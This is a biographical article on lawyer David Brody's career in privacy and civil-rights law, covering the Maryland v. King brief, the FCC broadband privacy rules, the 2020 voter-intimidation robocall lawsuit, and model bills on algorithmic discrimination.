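# David Brody: a career in privacy and civil-rights law

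## Legal training and first posts in privacy law

David Brody is an American lawyer who works on privacy and on civil rights in technology. In 2019 he founded the Digital Justice Initiative, a program on technology, privacy and racial justice at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The Committee, a racial-justice legal organization, was formed in 1963 at President Kennedy's request. Brody began a sabbatical around the start of 2025 and no longer works at the Committee. Leah Frazier now leads the Initiative. Brody's contributor page at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, *David Brody*, lists him as former director. The Lawyers' Committee's undated staff page, also titled *David Brody*, still lists him as managing attorney, which is out of date.

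### Five legal ideas

Brody's work often returns to a few legal ideas. One is *algorithmic discrimination*, which occurs when an automated system produces unequal treatment or unequal results for a protected group, such as a race or a sex. For example, if a company trains a résumé-sorting program on its past hires, and nearly all of them are men, the program may learn to mark down applicants who played on a women's soccer team, even though nobody programmed it to consider sex.

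The people in that example may not have intended any harm, which is why lawyers use the concept of *disparate impact*. A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. A minimum height of five feet ten for a desk job would qualify because it excludes most women and the work does not require height. American courts have long heard such claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Software is a harder case because an employer can offer as justification a correlation between what the program measures and job performance. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst addressed this problem in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2014), which a reviewer described in Jotwell's *Discrimination by Database* as an attempt to map Title VII doctrine onto data mining.

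A *private right of action* lets injured people sue under a law without waiting for a government agency to act. If a pharmacy illegally sells a customer's prescription history, the customer can take the pharmacy to court rather than only complain to an official. Businesses tend to resist such provisions because they can lead to class actions over small violations.

*Data minimization* is a rule that an organization may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under this rule, a flashlight app could not collect its user's contacts. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. If a state forbids shops to scan customers' faces without permission, and Congress then passes a weaker privacy law that displaces all state privacy laws, the state's residents lose their stronger rule. They may keep it if the federal law displaces only the state laws that conflict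 with it. According to the Lawyers' Committee, Brody asked for a national privacy law with anti-discrimination protections, data minimization and a private right of action in testimony to a House subcommittee in 2024.

### Harvard and the EPIC fellowship

Brody earned his law degree at Harvard. Neither the Lawyers' Committee nor the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and litigation group, gives the year or mentions any student writing in its biography of him. According to EPIC's *David Brody*, he began his career there as a fellow reporting to Alan Butler, then a counsel. Butler had joined in 2011 and, by EPIC's account, managed its litigation before becoming its executive director. Brody now sits on EPIC's board.

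EPIC does not give dates for the fellowship, but a Supreme Court brief of February 1, 2013, and an article from that March place Brody there in early 2013. He wrote the article, "Protecting Privacy: The Role of the Courts and Congress", with EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, for the American Bar Association's *Human Rights Magazine*. EPIC listed it in its 2013 annual report among its staff's articles from that year.

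The brief was an amicus brief, a written argument submitted to inform the court by someone who is not a party to the case. EPIC filed these routinely, and its annual report placed them in the tradition of the "Brandeis brief", named for Louis Brandeis, who as a lawyer in 1908 filled a brief with social facts where other lawyers would have cited precedents. EPIC's lawyers researched what governments and companies were doing with personal data, so a new lawyer's job involved investigation as well as legal argument. Members of EPIC's advisory board reviewed and endorsed the briefs.

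### The brief in *Maryland v. King*

In 2003 a man with a gun and a covered face broke into a woman's home in Salisbury, Maryland, and raped her. Police obtained his DNA but could not identify him, as Justice Anthony Kennedy recounted in *Maryland, Petitioner v. Alonzo Jay King, Jr* (2013). In 2009 officers arrested Alonzo King for menacing a group of people with a shotgun and swabbed his cheek at booking. Maryland had amended its DNA Collection Act the year before to let police take samples from people arrested for a violent crime or burglary, before any conviction.

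King's profile matched the 2003 sample. According to EPIC's *Maryland v. King*, a grand jury indicted him for rape solely on the basis of that match. Police then obtained a warrant for a second swab, which also matched, and King was sentenced to life without parole. Maryland's highest court reversed. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the judges reasoned that an arrested person is still presumed innocent. They rejected Maryland's claim that it wanted the DNA to identify people in custody, since fingerprints and photographs do that faster. They concluded that the real purpose was to solve old crimes, and that a general interest in solving crimes could not justify a search without a warrant or suspicion. Maryland appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed in November 2012 to hear the case.

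A library catalogue lists Rotenberg, Butler and Brody (2013) as the authors of EPIC's brief supporting King, under the title *In the Supreme Court of the United States, State of Maryland, petitioner*. Twenty-six technical experts and legal scholars joined it. The brief argued that collecting DNA without a warrant was unconstitutional. When EPIC (2013) announced the brief, it emphasized the brief's account of the "dramatic and unpredictable" growth of government DNA collection over the previous decade. The national DNA database once held only sex offenders' profiles. It later added those of other convicts and parolees, and in 2008 the Attorney General ordered a sample from every person arrested under federal authority.

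EPIC also worried about what happens after the swab. The government keeps the physical sample, which contains the person's whole genetic makeup, and no statute required federal authorities to discard it. Searches for partial matches can lead the police to a suspect's relatives, who have never been arrested.

Defenders of the Maryland law could fairly reply that a DNA profile works as a very good fingerprint. Laboratories built each profile from thirteen stretches of non-coding DNA, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advances in DNA Analysis*, markers of this kind are not associated with traits such as height, eye color or susceptibility to a disease. But that reply doesn't address the stored samples, which were much of what EPIC feared. The two sides disagreed partly about whether a court should judge the search by what the police do with DNA now or by what they could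 do with it later.

King lost, 5 to 4, on June 3, 2013. Kennedy accepted that a cheek swab is a search and weighed the intrusion against the government's interest. He reasoned that the swab was physically slight, that people under arrest can expect less privacy, and that the state had a strong interest in knowing whom it was holding, including that person's criminal history. He compared the procedure to fingerprinting. SCOTUSblog's *Maryland v. King* notes that the holding is limited to cases where officers have probable cause to arrest someone for a serious offense and bring that person to the station to be held.

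The votes crossed the Court's usual ideological lines. The liberal Justice Stephen Breyer joined Kennedy's majority (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Maryland v. King*, 2013). The conservative Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the dissent, which Justices Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan joined. Scalia argued that the Fourth Amendment flatly forbids searches without suspicion when they are meant to detect ordinary crime, and that "identification" poorly described what Maryland was doing.

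That is closer to the Maryland court's reasoning than to EPIC's argument about genetic privacy, so the four dissenting votes are weak evidence that the brief persuaded anyone. EPIC's annual report noted that Breyer had cited its brief in a surveillance case the same year, but did not claim a citation in *King*.

The brief's warning about growth has proved more accurate. In October 2019 the Justice Department proposed a rule that would in effect require the Department of Homeland Security to take DNA from any non-US person it detained. EPIC joined a coalition against the rule. In the news log on an archived version of its *Maryland v. King* page, EPIC referred to what it had told the Court in 2013.

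EPIC's own accounts of the brief discuss only privacy. The catalogue's summary lists the likely disproportionate effect on minorities among the brief's issues, which would be an early sign of Brody's later interest in race, but the cataloguer may have been describing the wider dispute. The summary also gives the question as whether the Court should take the case, which it had done months earlier.

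### Two clerkships

Brody also clerked for two District of Columbia judges, Frederick Weisberg of the Superior Court and Stephen Glickman of the Court of Appeals. The Superior Court is the District's trial court, and the Court of Appeals is its highest local court, equivalent to a state supreme court and separate from the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Law clerks research the legal questions in a judge's cases and help draft opinions, so Brody would have seen how local cases are handled both at trial and on appeal. Clerks' work is confidential, and no public record links him to a particular case.

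These dates are also uncertain. EPIC places the fellowship at the start of Brody's career, and he was at the Federal Communications Commission for at least part of the work on its 2016 privacy rules. The clerkships most likely came between the two.

### The broadband privacy order

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates U.S. telephone, broadcast and internet networks. Brody worked in its Wireline Competition Bureau, which handles policy on wired telephone and broadband service. The Lawyers' Committee says he "helped write" the federal rules on broadband customers' privacy, and Tech Policy Press also mentions other regulatory matters. Neither specifies which parts he drafted, so the rules indicate the kind of work he did but are poor evidence of his own opinions.

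The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted its broadband privacy rules on October 27, 2016, by three votes to two, after receiving more than 275,000 submissions. Its authority came from section 222 of the Communications Act, which Congress had added in 1996 to make telecommunications carriers protect their customers' confidential information. The FCC had since reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, which brought internet providers under the section. The FCC's *Protecting the Privacy of Customers of Broadband and Other Telecommunications Services* (2016) lists mostly familiar harms, such as identity theft and embarrassment, but also includes opaque judgments about people, "including discrimination".

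How much say a customer had depended on how sensitive the data was. For sensitive data a provider needed *opt-in* approval: unless the customer agreed, the answer was no. The Commission put a good deal in this class:

- financial and health information, and Social Security numbers
- precise location
- information about children
- the content of communications
- the history of websites visited and apps used

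Providers needed only *opt-out* approval for all other information that identified a customer, such as an email address or the type of plan, so they could use or share it until the customer objected. They needed no approval to use data for running the service itself, such as delivering a message to the right person. Most people never change a default setting, so requiring opt-in approval for browsing history had large consequences for any provider that hoped to sell advertising.

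The commissioners also prohibited providers from refusing service to people who would not give up their privacy. A provider could still offer a discount in exchange for data if it explained the bargain clearly and the customer actively agreed. The commissioners only encouraged carriers to consider data minimization. They preempted state privacy laws only where these were inconsistent with the federal rules, citing the states' "valuable role" in protecting consumers. Customers could still use the Commission's complaint procedures, and the commissioners promised to propose rules in February 2017 on contracts that force customers into private arbitration.

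The two dissenters, Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly, objected that the rules did not cover websites. Google and Facebook also collected people's browsing habits, often in great detail, but they were regulated by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which did not treat browsing history in general as sensitive. A broadband company could therefore need opt-in consent to use a record of a website visit that a search company could use without it. Pai and O'Rielly thought this was unfair to the providers and confusing to the public.

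The majority answered that Section 222 applies to carriers and the FCC could not extend it to websites. It also argued that a provider is the customer's "on ramp" to the internet and can see which sites a household visits, when, for how long and on what devices, while a website mostly sees its own visitors. People can also leave a website in a second, but many have only one or two broadband companies to choose from. These arguments explain why the FCC regulated providers, but they do not remove the gap the dissenters had found, since an advertising network that follows people across thousands of sites also sees a great deal. Congress could have closed the gap by holding websites to the stricter standard.

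In March 2017, the Senate voted 50 to 48 to cancel the FCC's privacy rules under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature, cancel a recent federal rule. The House followed by 215 to 205, and President Trump signed the resolution on April 3. The opt-in and opt-out requirements had never taken effect, because the White House budget office had not yet approved their paperwork. Under the Act, a later FCC majority could not reissue the rules in substantially the same form unless Congress passed a new law.

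## Founding the Digital Justice Initiative and going to court, 2019 to 2024

After the FCC, Brody went to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, where he launched the Digital Justice Initiative in 2019. EPIC gives the year of the launch but not the year he arrived. His title for most of this period was managing attorney, and the Lawyers' Committee (2024) still used it when he testified to a House subcommittee on April 17, 2024. EPIC calls him the program's founding director in a later biography. The Committee may have promoted him between the hearing and his sabbatical, or EPIC may have used "director" loosely to mean the person in charge.

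### The program's work

The Committee was working on racist threats and online harassment before 2019. It had sued on behalf of a student whom neo-Nazis harassed online and filed an amicus brief for protesters whom a crowd attacked at a Trump campaign rally. These cases probably help explain why it wanted a permanent program on technology. Brody brought experience in privacy and communications law. In November 2019 the Committee sent an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warning that the company could be liable for civil-rights violations.

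An early version of the program's web page, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, listed *digital redlining* among the program's top priorities. Redlining was banks' practice of refusing loans in Black neighborhoods. A digital version might be an advertising system that rarely shows housing ads to Black users. The program also worked on privacy, facial recognition, online voter suppression and online hate.

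The page connected these subjects with the slogan "Privacy rights are civil rights." The reasoning is that people need personal information to single someone out, whether to deny her a loan, harass her or scare her away from the polls. The program objected to facial recognition partly because many systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned people, especially women. Better engineering would answer that objection but not the program's second one, that police could do harm even with an accurate system if they used it to watch Black neighborhoods more closely than others.

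A later version of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law page refers to AI instead of "complex algorithms" and adds health care, policing and public benefits to its list of concerns. It also describes a lawsuit over the second Trump administration's cancellation of internet-access grants, so Brody's successor may have contributed to the longer list.

Besides bringing lawsuits, the program's staff watched for voter suppression online and reported it to platforms or the authorities, and Brody drafted model legislation. In 2020 the program told the FCC, where Brody had worked a few years earlier, about a neo-Nazi who was sending racist and antisemitic robocalls, and briefed officials on why these did more harm than ordinary robocalls. The FCC fined the caller nearly $13 million. The Committee credits the program rather than any one person.

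Damon Hewitt, the Committee's president and executive director, spoke publicly for it in the program's largest cases. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Advisory Council* notes that he had earlier practiced for over ten years at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund.

### The robocalls of August 2020

On August 26, 2020, Message Communications sent a recorded message to 85,307 telephone numbers, 5,494 of them with New York area codes. Jack Burkman, a Washington lobbyist, and Jacob Wohl, a political operative from California, had paid the company to send it. FindLaw reproduces the court ruling that describes these events, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*.

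The speaker gave her name as Tamika Taylor and said she was calling from a civil-rights organization. She told listeners that if they voted by mail, their personal information would go into a public database that police would use to track down old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She also said the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was pushing to use the records to track people for mandatory vaccines. She ended by telling them to "beware of vote by mail".

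The claims were false. A commissioner of the New York State Board of Elections declared that no such database existed in the state, and a Stanford political scientist found no evidence for any of the three warnings.

The men's emails showed that they were targeting Black voters. Wohl had advertised for a Black voice actress, and he suggested sending the recording to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities. A few hours after the calls went out, Burkman wrote happily about the "angry black call backs" he was getting. In a fundraising prospectus the year before, Wohl had described plans to reduce turnout among Democratic voters, including Black voters.

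In Detroit, a women's group run by the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation was calling people about the census. Its organizers reassigned staff to correct the message, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $20,000 in time and resources.

### The lawsuit

The Lawyers' Committee and the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe sued in federal court in New York on October 16, 2020, on behalf of the Coalition and eight voters from New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio. With the election less than three weeks away, the lawyers asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order a judge can issue before deciding the case.

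In *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025), Brody disclosed that he had represented plaintiffs in the suit. The U.S. District Court, S.D. New York's *National Coalition on Black Civic Part. v. Wohl* (2023) lists him and Marc Epstein, also of the Committee, among the counsel. The counsel list in the same court's restraining order, *Nat'l Coal. on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* (2020), includes no Committee lawyers, although the Committee helped bring the case, so Brody's absence from it is poor evidence that he joined late. Both lists include Amy Walsh and Rene Kathawala of Orrick, John Libby of Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, and Aaron Gold, who was at Kelley Drye & Warren by 2023. The lists do not show who wrote or argued what.

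Burkman and Wohl came to the first hearing without a lawyer and admitted that they had prepared the message and had it sent. Two days later, on October 28, Judge Victor Marrero granted the order. He called their conduct "electoral terror" and told them to send a second call to everyone who had received the first, explaining the court's findings. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023), he still could not tell on October 30, four days before the election, whether they had complied.

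New York's attorney general, Letitia James, joined the suit in May 2021 and added claims against Message Communications and its owner. The company invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields an "interactive computer service" from liability for what other people say through it. Law & Crime reported that Marrero did not accept the defense because it was not clear that Congress had meant to protect this kind of company. The company settled, paying New York $50,000 and agreeing to screen election-related calls, according to the Lawyers' Committee's case page, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation vs. Wohl*. Acting on a tip from the Committee, the FCC also proposed fining Burkman and Wohl $5,134,500.

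On March 8, 2023, Marrero ruled for the plaintiffs on every claim without a trial, because he found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. The claims rested on these laws:

| Law | Who used it | What they had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act of 1965, section 11(b) | All plaintiffs | The men intimidated, threatened or coerced people over voting, or tried to |
| Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 | All plaintiffs | They conspired to intimidate or threaten eligible voters in a federal election |
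| Civil Rights Act of 1957 | New York | They intimidated people for the purpose of interfering with the right to vote |
| New York Civil Rights Law | New York | They discriminated by race and hindered New Yorkers' free exercise of the vote |
| New York Executive Law | New York | They committed repeated fraud or illegality in the course of business |

Burkman and Wohl pointed out that all eight individual plaintiffs were white and had voted. Marrero answered that neither federal law the voters relied on requires a racial motive, and that attempted intimidation is illegal even if it fails. The calls had also affected some of the plaintiffs. Gene Steinberg, who had an old nonviolent conviction, gave up his plan to vote by mail, went to the polls during the pandemic, and later had his name removed from the voter rolls.

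### The free-speech defense

Burkman and Wohl's main defense was the First Amendment. They said they had offered an opinion on mail voting, a subject of national debate, and that any exaggeration was ordinary political hyperbole.

Marrero held that the message was a "true threat", a category of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. His test was whether a reasonable listener who knows the context would take the words as a threat of injury. He reasoned that the injury need not be violent. Arrest and debt collection were enough, and forced vaccination was a threat to the body. He also drew on an amicus brief by EPIC, Brody's first employer, about the importance of voters' privacy. The speaker's warnings all relied on voters' fear that strangers would get their personal information.

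This reading of "threat" is debatable. Burkman and Wohl warned of action by the police, lenders and the CDC, not by themselves. The Supreme Court has described true threats as including statements in which a speaker means to express an intent to commit unlawful violence. Marrero read that description as allowing for other kinds of threat, and he relied on an appeals court decision that used the word "injury" without limiting it to violence. The Justice Department also told him that section 11(b) covers threats of economic or legal harm.

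Because section 11(b) does not require proof of intent, it might also be used against people who pass on a false rumor in good faith. Mary Winter, one of the plaintiffs, had played the recording to someone else. Marrero said she had not broken the law, because in context she was warning people about the call rather than trying to frighten them. That reasoning protects Winter, but it depends heavily on how a judge reads the context.

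He gave a second reason, which looks stronger than the first and does not depend on calling the message a threat. The statements were verifiably false, and the government has a compelling interest in protecting voters from intimidation. He added that mail voting is a matter of election procedure, unlike the candidates and policies on a ballot. The defendants fairly pointed out that politicians were arguing fiercely about mail voting in 2020, but that does not justify inventing a police database to keep people from voting by mail.

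The two sides settled in April 2024, a week before a jury was due to decide on remedies, according to Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators*. The plaintiffs' announcement, reposted in Style Magazine's *Individuals Behind Robocalls to Intimidate Black Voters Agree to Pay*, put the agreed payments at $393,000. Some newspapers reported a much larger sum because, as The Independent explained, the men had accepted a $1 million judgment, which would rise to $1.25 million if they failed to pay at least $105,000 by the end of the year. The $393,000 was therefore the amount they owed if they paid on time.

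For eight years, they may not send false or threatening mass messages about elections, and they need the plaintiffs' agreement before sending any unsolicited ones. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Marrero's reading of the First Amendment, and other judges can reject it.

### Older laws and new technology

Congress passed the Ku Klux Klan Act when masked men were attacking Black voters. In his 2020 order, Marrero compared their guns and torches with the defendants' telephones and computers. He thought the modern methods might do more damage to free elections because they reach more people at once. The Act forbids conspiracies to intimidate voters without specifying the tools, so he could apply it to robocalls without a new law.

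The Lawyers' Committee had used the same approach in *Dumpson v. Ade*. Taylor Dumpson was the first Black woman to become student body president at American University. After her inauguration in 2017, someone hung nooses on campus to target her, and a neo-Nazi website singled her out for a campaign of threats and abuse. Her lawyers sued under the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act, which protects equal access to education and to *public accommodations* (businesses and institutions that serve the public).

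Dumpson's lawyers used public-accommodations law, which is typically applied to a restaurant or shop that turns a customer away, against outsiders who had harassed her over the internet. The court agreed that online harassment can unlawfully interfere with someone's equal enjoyment of a public accommodation, and awarded her more than $725,000. The Lawyers' Committee says no American court had ruled this way before. The Committee dates the suit to 2017 and the docket number is from 2018, but either way the case began before Brody launched the program. The Committee does not say in its account whether he worked on it.

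A local statute can be useful in such cases because federal law has gaps. Brody has pointed out that federal law allows a store to discriminate against women, while most state laws do not.

Courts have not always agreed with the Committee. In *Nwanguma v. Trump*, protesters sued over the attack on them at a 2016 campaign rally in Louisville, Kentucky. The Committee argued in its amicus brief that Trump had incited the violence and used coded racist language to encourage it. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the protesters had not adequately alleged incitement. Context did not save their case, though it had helped the robocall plaintiffs, who also had the defendants' emails and a script full of checkable falsehoods.

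The Committee has argued for limits on punishing speech. It joined more than thirty organizations to support a 14-year-old whose school suspended her from the cheerleading team for swearing on social media over a weekend. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in her favor in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), but left schools able to act against bullying and harassment.

### The Capitol Police officers' suit

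In August 2021 the Committee sued Donald Trump, his campaign, the Proud Boys, the Oath Keepers and others on behalf of eight Capitol Police officers whom rioters had injured or threatened on January 6. Its co-counsel was the law firm Selendy Gay (2026). The case, *Smith v. Trump*, relies on the Ku Klux Klan Act and a District of Columbia law against bias-related crimes. The Committee lists it among the Digital Justice Initiative's cases but does not name the lawyers, so Brody's role is uncertain.

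The main obstacle has been presidential immunity, which protects a president from civil suits over official acts. In February 2022, Judge Amit Mehta refused to dismiss the claims against Trump, and an appeals court upheld his decision. On March 31, 2026, with more evidence before him, Mehta again rejected most of the immunity defense. He found that Trump's speech near the White House on the morning of January 6 was not an official act (Kunzelman, 2026, *Trump isn't immune from civil claims that his Jan. 6 rally speech*). He found that Trump's later remarks in the Rose Garden and his dealings with Justice Department officials were official, so the officers cannot sue over those.

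Trump's 2:24 p.m. tweet, which said Vice President Mike Pence had lacked courage, was harder to classify. Trump posted it as rioters were entering the Capitol. Mehta ruled that it was official because two senior aides had just urged Trump to stop the riot, and he tweeted after refusing. The plaintiffs objected that by this logic even organizing a poker game would become official if an aide had advised against it. Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026) reported that Mehta kept to his ruling on July 22 but thought the question close enough to let the plaintiffs appeal immediately.

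Bloomberg Law's *Trump Wins Delay to Jan. 6 Civil Suits During Bid for Immunity* (2026) reports that he had already paused most of the January 6 suits in June while Trump appealed. Law360's *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act* reports that the Justice Department has told the appeals court that the speech was official too. If the judges agree, the officers would lose much of their case against Trump, but they could still pursue the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers, who cannot claim presidential immunity.

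## Draft laws and testimony to Congress, 2019 to 2024

Brody used old statutes in his court cases about new technology, but he also wanted Congress to write new laws. Between 2019 and 2024 he worked on two model bills and testified in the House about two federal privacy bills, but none of the four became law.

### The 2019 model bill

Free Press announced the Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act on March 11, 2019 (Free Press, 2019). Its political arm, Free Press Action, which campaigns on media and internet policy, had written the bill with the Lawyers' Committee. Brody was then the Committee's counsel and senior fellow for privacy and technology. He and Gaurav Laroia of Free Press Action explained the bill in the Free Press essay *Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights*. Neither organization says who wrote which part of the bill.

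Brody and Laroia argued that Congress had written the civil-rights laws of the 1960s for physical businesses. Courts did not consistently apply the 1964 Act's rules on public accommodations to websites, and the Voting Rights Act prohibited intimidating voters but not deceiving them. The model bill would have closed both gaps, so the lawyers in the robocall case could have sued over the lies about mail voting without having to show that the lies were also threats.

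*The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (2019), a draft law published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, would prohibit using personal information to discriminate in housing, employment, credit, insurance or education. The Committee based this prohibition on the Fair Housing Act and similar statutes, according to its *Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* (2019). The draft would also require companies, except small businesses, to audit themselves for discrimination every year.

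The bill's data-minimization rule was looser than the one Brody later supported. A company could use personal data for any purpose listed in its privacy notice, and needed a customer's express consent only if an ordinary person would not foresee the use. The rule was stricter for fingerprints, precise location and a few other kinds of data, which a company could use only if the service required them.

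Anyone could sue over a violation and collect $16,500 or three times the actual damage, whichever was greater. Each affected person counted as a separate violation. A company that misused the data of 100,000 people could in theory have owed $1.65 billion, though a judge would have had to consider the company's size and how serious the violations were.

The draft left most state laws in place, and federal law would displace one only if the FTC found, case by case, that the two were inconsistent. Brody and Laroia reasoned that housing and job discrimination almost always involves personal information, so a privacy law that broadly displaced state laws might also remove state civil-rights protections.

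### Testimony on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act

On June 14, 2022, Brody testified to a House subcommittee about the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). In his written testimony, *Statement of David Brody* (2022), he called the bill the first major comprehensive privacy proposal to gain support from both parties and in both chambers. He welcomed its ban on discriminatory uses of data and its requirement that companies test their algorithms for bias.

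Brody gave many examples of the harm he wanted to prevent. Amazon had used a hiring program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Some online stores set prices partly by how far a shopper lived from a competitor's shop. Poorer neighborhoods often have few shops, partly because of past segregation, so their residents paid more. The stores didn't need to consider race to cause this harm, so Brody wanted tests for disparate impact as well as a ban on deliberate discrimination.

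Brody also praised the bill's data-minimization rule. He thought it much better than "notice and consent", the usual system in which a company may do almost anything once a customer accepts a long privacy policy. He argued that internet users should not have to understand the data trade, just as drivers do not have to understand an engine to expect a safe car.

His main criticism was that the private right of action was too weak:

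- People could not sue until four years after the law took effect.
- They could recover compensation for their losses, but no punitive damages or fixed sum per violation.
- They could not sue over the data-minimization rule, which Brody considered the bill's core protection.
- They would lose their rights if their first complaint to the company omitted a particular sentence.

Another clause barred people from asking a company for money until certain conditions were met. Brody pointed out that, read literally, it would stop customers from requesting refunds and businesses from sending each other invoices.

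The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA by a wide margin, but the full House never voted on it (Jain, 2024, *Testimony of Samir C. Jain*).

### The Online Civil Rights Act

By late 2023 Congress was paying more attention to artificial intelligence, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer said in November that AI legislation was months away. The Lawyers' Committee published its own model bill on December 15, 2023 (Tech Policy Press, *Online Civil Rights Act*, 2023). The legislation Schumer had predicted had still not arrived in March 2024, and *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act* (Miller, 2024) described the Committee as trying to fill the gap.

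The Lawyers' Committee adapted much of the bill from the ADPPA and borrowed from other proposals, including the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act and a District of Columbia bill against algorithmic discrimination. It credits the drafting to the organization as a whole. The bill's last page gives the email address of the Digital Justice Initiative, which Brody led, and he publicly presented the bill as a "roadmap" for Congress. He probably played a large part in the drafting, but no source identifies the passages he wrote. Five civil-rights groups endorsed the bill at its launch: the NAACP, the National Urban League, the National Action Network, the National Council of Negro Women, and the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, which was a plaintiff in the robocall case.

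The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) applies to *developers*, who make or substantially modify an algorithm, and *deployers*, who use one. A company can be both. The bill covers algorithms that use AI or a technique of similar complexity and that play a part in a "consequential action", such as a decision about a job, a home, a loan, medical care or bail. This includes algorithms that only advise a human decision-maker, so a company could not avoid the bill by having an employee approve each result.

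Developers and deployers may not discriminate on the basis of race, sex, religion, disability or several other traits, including income level and limited English. Age is not on the list. The ban covers disparate impact, so if a program affects one group worse than another, the company has to show that the program is necessary for a substantial, legitimate purpose. Even then, the company loses if the person suing shows that an alternative would serve that purpose with less harm to the group.

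This is a demanding answer to the problem Barocas and Selbst raised, since a correlation with job performance would not be enough to prove that a program is necessary. The person suing also would not have to identify which part of the program caused the difference. A court would assess the program as a whole unless the company proved that the program's parts could be separated.

Before releasing or using a program, a company has to check whether harm is plausible. If so, it has to hire an independent auditor; otherwise, it records its finding and can proceed. The developer's auditor examines the design, the training data and the search for less discriminatory alternatives, while the deployer's auditor examines the planned use. Deployers repeat the process every year and send a summary to the developer, which has to consider whether the program needs changes. The FTC receives the full reports,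 and the public gets summaries.

The bill also imposes a duty of care, under which nobody may sell or use an algorithm that is not "safe and effective". An effective program works as well as its maker advertises. The Committee's summary, also titled *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), describes the safety test partly as a rule against unfair practices, but the test is much stricter than the one the FTC usually applies. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company therefore passes if any one of these conditions is missing. Under the model bill, a company would have to reach all three conclusions: that substantial harm is unlikely, that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, and that people can reasonably avoid the program. A hospital's program for reading emergency scans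 might fail, however many lives it saved, because an unconscious patient cannot avoid it.

### A tenant-screening program under the bill

Suppose a software company sells landlords a program that scores rental applicants. The program was trained on past tenants' credit histories, eviction cases and missed payments. One landlord rejects everyone who scores below 60. In a year, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply, and the landlord rejects 400 of the Black applicants and 250 of the white applicants.

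The software company is the developer and the landlord is the deployer. Harm was plausible from the start, because the program can keep someone from getting a home, so both needed an audit before anyone applied. The developer's auditor should have asked how the program treats different groups and whether a fairer version was possible. The landlord's auditor should have looked at the cutoff of 60. At the end of the year, the landlord's next audit would reveal the gap between 40 percent and 25 percent, and the landlord would have to send the developer a summary.

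A Black applicant rejected by the landlord could request an explanation, which would have to give at least the three most significant factors in the decision. Suppose one was an eviction case she had won. She could sue and point to the gap in rejection rates. The landlord might answer that the program is necessary to find tenants who will pay the rent. She would win if she then showed that a version of the program without dismissed eviction cases predicts payment just as well and rejects only 300 Black applicants.

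If no such version existed and the landlord proved that the program was necessary, her disparate-impact claim would fail even if the gap in rejection rates remained, because the bill does not require equal rates. She might still have a claim under the duty of care, because renters can hardly avoid screening if most landlords in a city use it.

The FTC, state officials or the applicant could enforce the law. A court could award her $15,000 per violation or three times her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages. Before suing, she would have to notify the FTC and her state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to say whether they would join the case. The landlord could not use a clause in the application form to force her into arbitration or keep her out of a class action. If all 400 rejected Black applicants sued together and the court counted one violation for each,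 they could win $6 million.

### Testimony on the American Privacy Rights Act

On April 7, 2024, the chairs of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one from each party, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). The draft built on the ADPPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Brody testified about APRA ten days later, and InsuranceNewsNet reposted his written testimony as *House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Lawyers' Committee*.

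Brody called the draft an "imperfect but needed bargain". He liked that it let people opt out of having an algorithm make major decisions about them and barred companies from forcing discrimination claims into arbitration. But several states had passed strong privacy laws since 2022, and he argued that a federal law would have to be at least as strong to justify displacing them. Accepting displacement on that condition was a concession, because the 2019 model bill would have preserved almost all state privacy laws, whatever the federal standard.

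Brody asked for changes to the anti-discrimination rules because the draft exempted advertising of economic opportunities to "underrepresented populations or members of protected classes". He warned that the exemption would allow "whites only" retail ads, since everyone has a race and a sex and so belongs to a protected class. He also objected that the draft did not define "underrepresented". The 2019 model bill had a similar exemption, also without a definition, but it required such advertising to be fair and non-predatory. In 2023 the Committee had used narrower wording, which allowed companies only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

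Representative Yvette Clarke asked Brody about the exemption at the hearing. He answered that people learn about opportunities through targeted ads, and that advertisers had excluded minority communities from some of them, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024). He told another member that fingerprints and genetic data need special protection because nobody can change them after a breach.

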